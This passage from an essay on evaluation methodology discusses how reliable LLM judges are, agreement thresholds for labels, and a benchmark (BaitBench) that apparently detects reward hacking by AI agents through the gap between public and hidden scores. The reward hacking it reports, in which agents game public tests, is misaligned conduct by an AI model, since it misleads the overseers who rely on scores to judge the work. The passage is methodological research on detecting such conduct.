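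- **What the agents actually did.** A count of runs with no real attempt would have made Kimi's zero much harder to misread.

LLM judges need further checks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when judges compared the same two answers repeatedly, their preference flipped 13.6% of the time on average. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Papers should therefore publish the exact prompt and the results of repeated judgments. They should also test the judge on the benchmark's own runs rather than rely on its good record elsewhere. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), only two judges ranked in the top three on all three test benchmarks.

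Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for measuring safety or risk, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or compliance. The last two thresholds are his own suggestions and have no special authority, but tying the minimum to how the labels will be used is sensible. Researchers should choose the minimum before they see the results.

None of this establishes validity, which needs evidence from outside the labels. BaitBench nearly provides some. On the no-signal task, the median drop in accuracy between public and hidden data was 25 percentage points for judgments of "hack" and half a point for the rest. But the judges had seen the hidden scores, so Prasad and colleagues call this a coherence check, not independent validation. Hiding those scores from a second set of judges would make the test independent, because they would have to identify hacks from the agents'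 behaviour, and their judgments could then be shown wrong using the hidden data.
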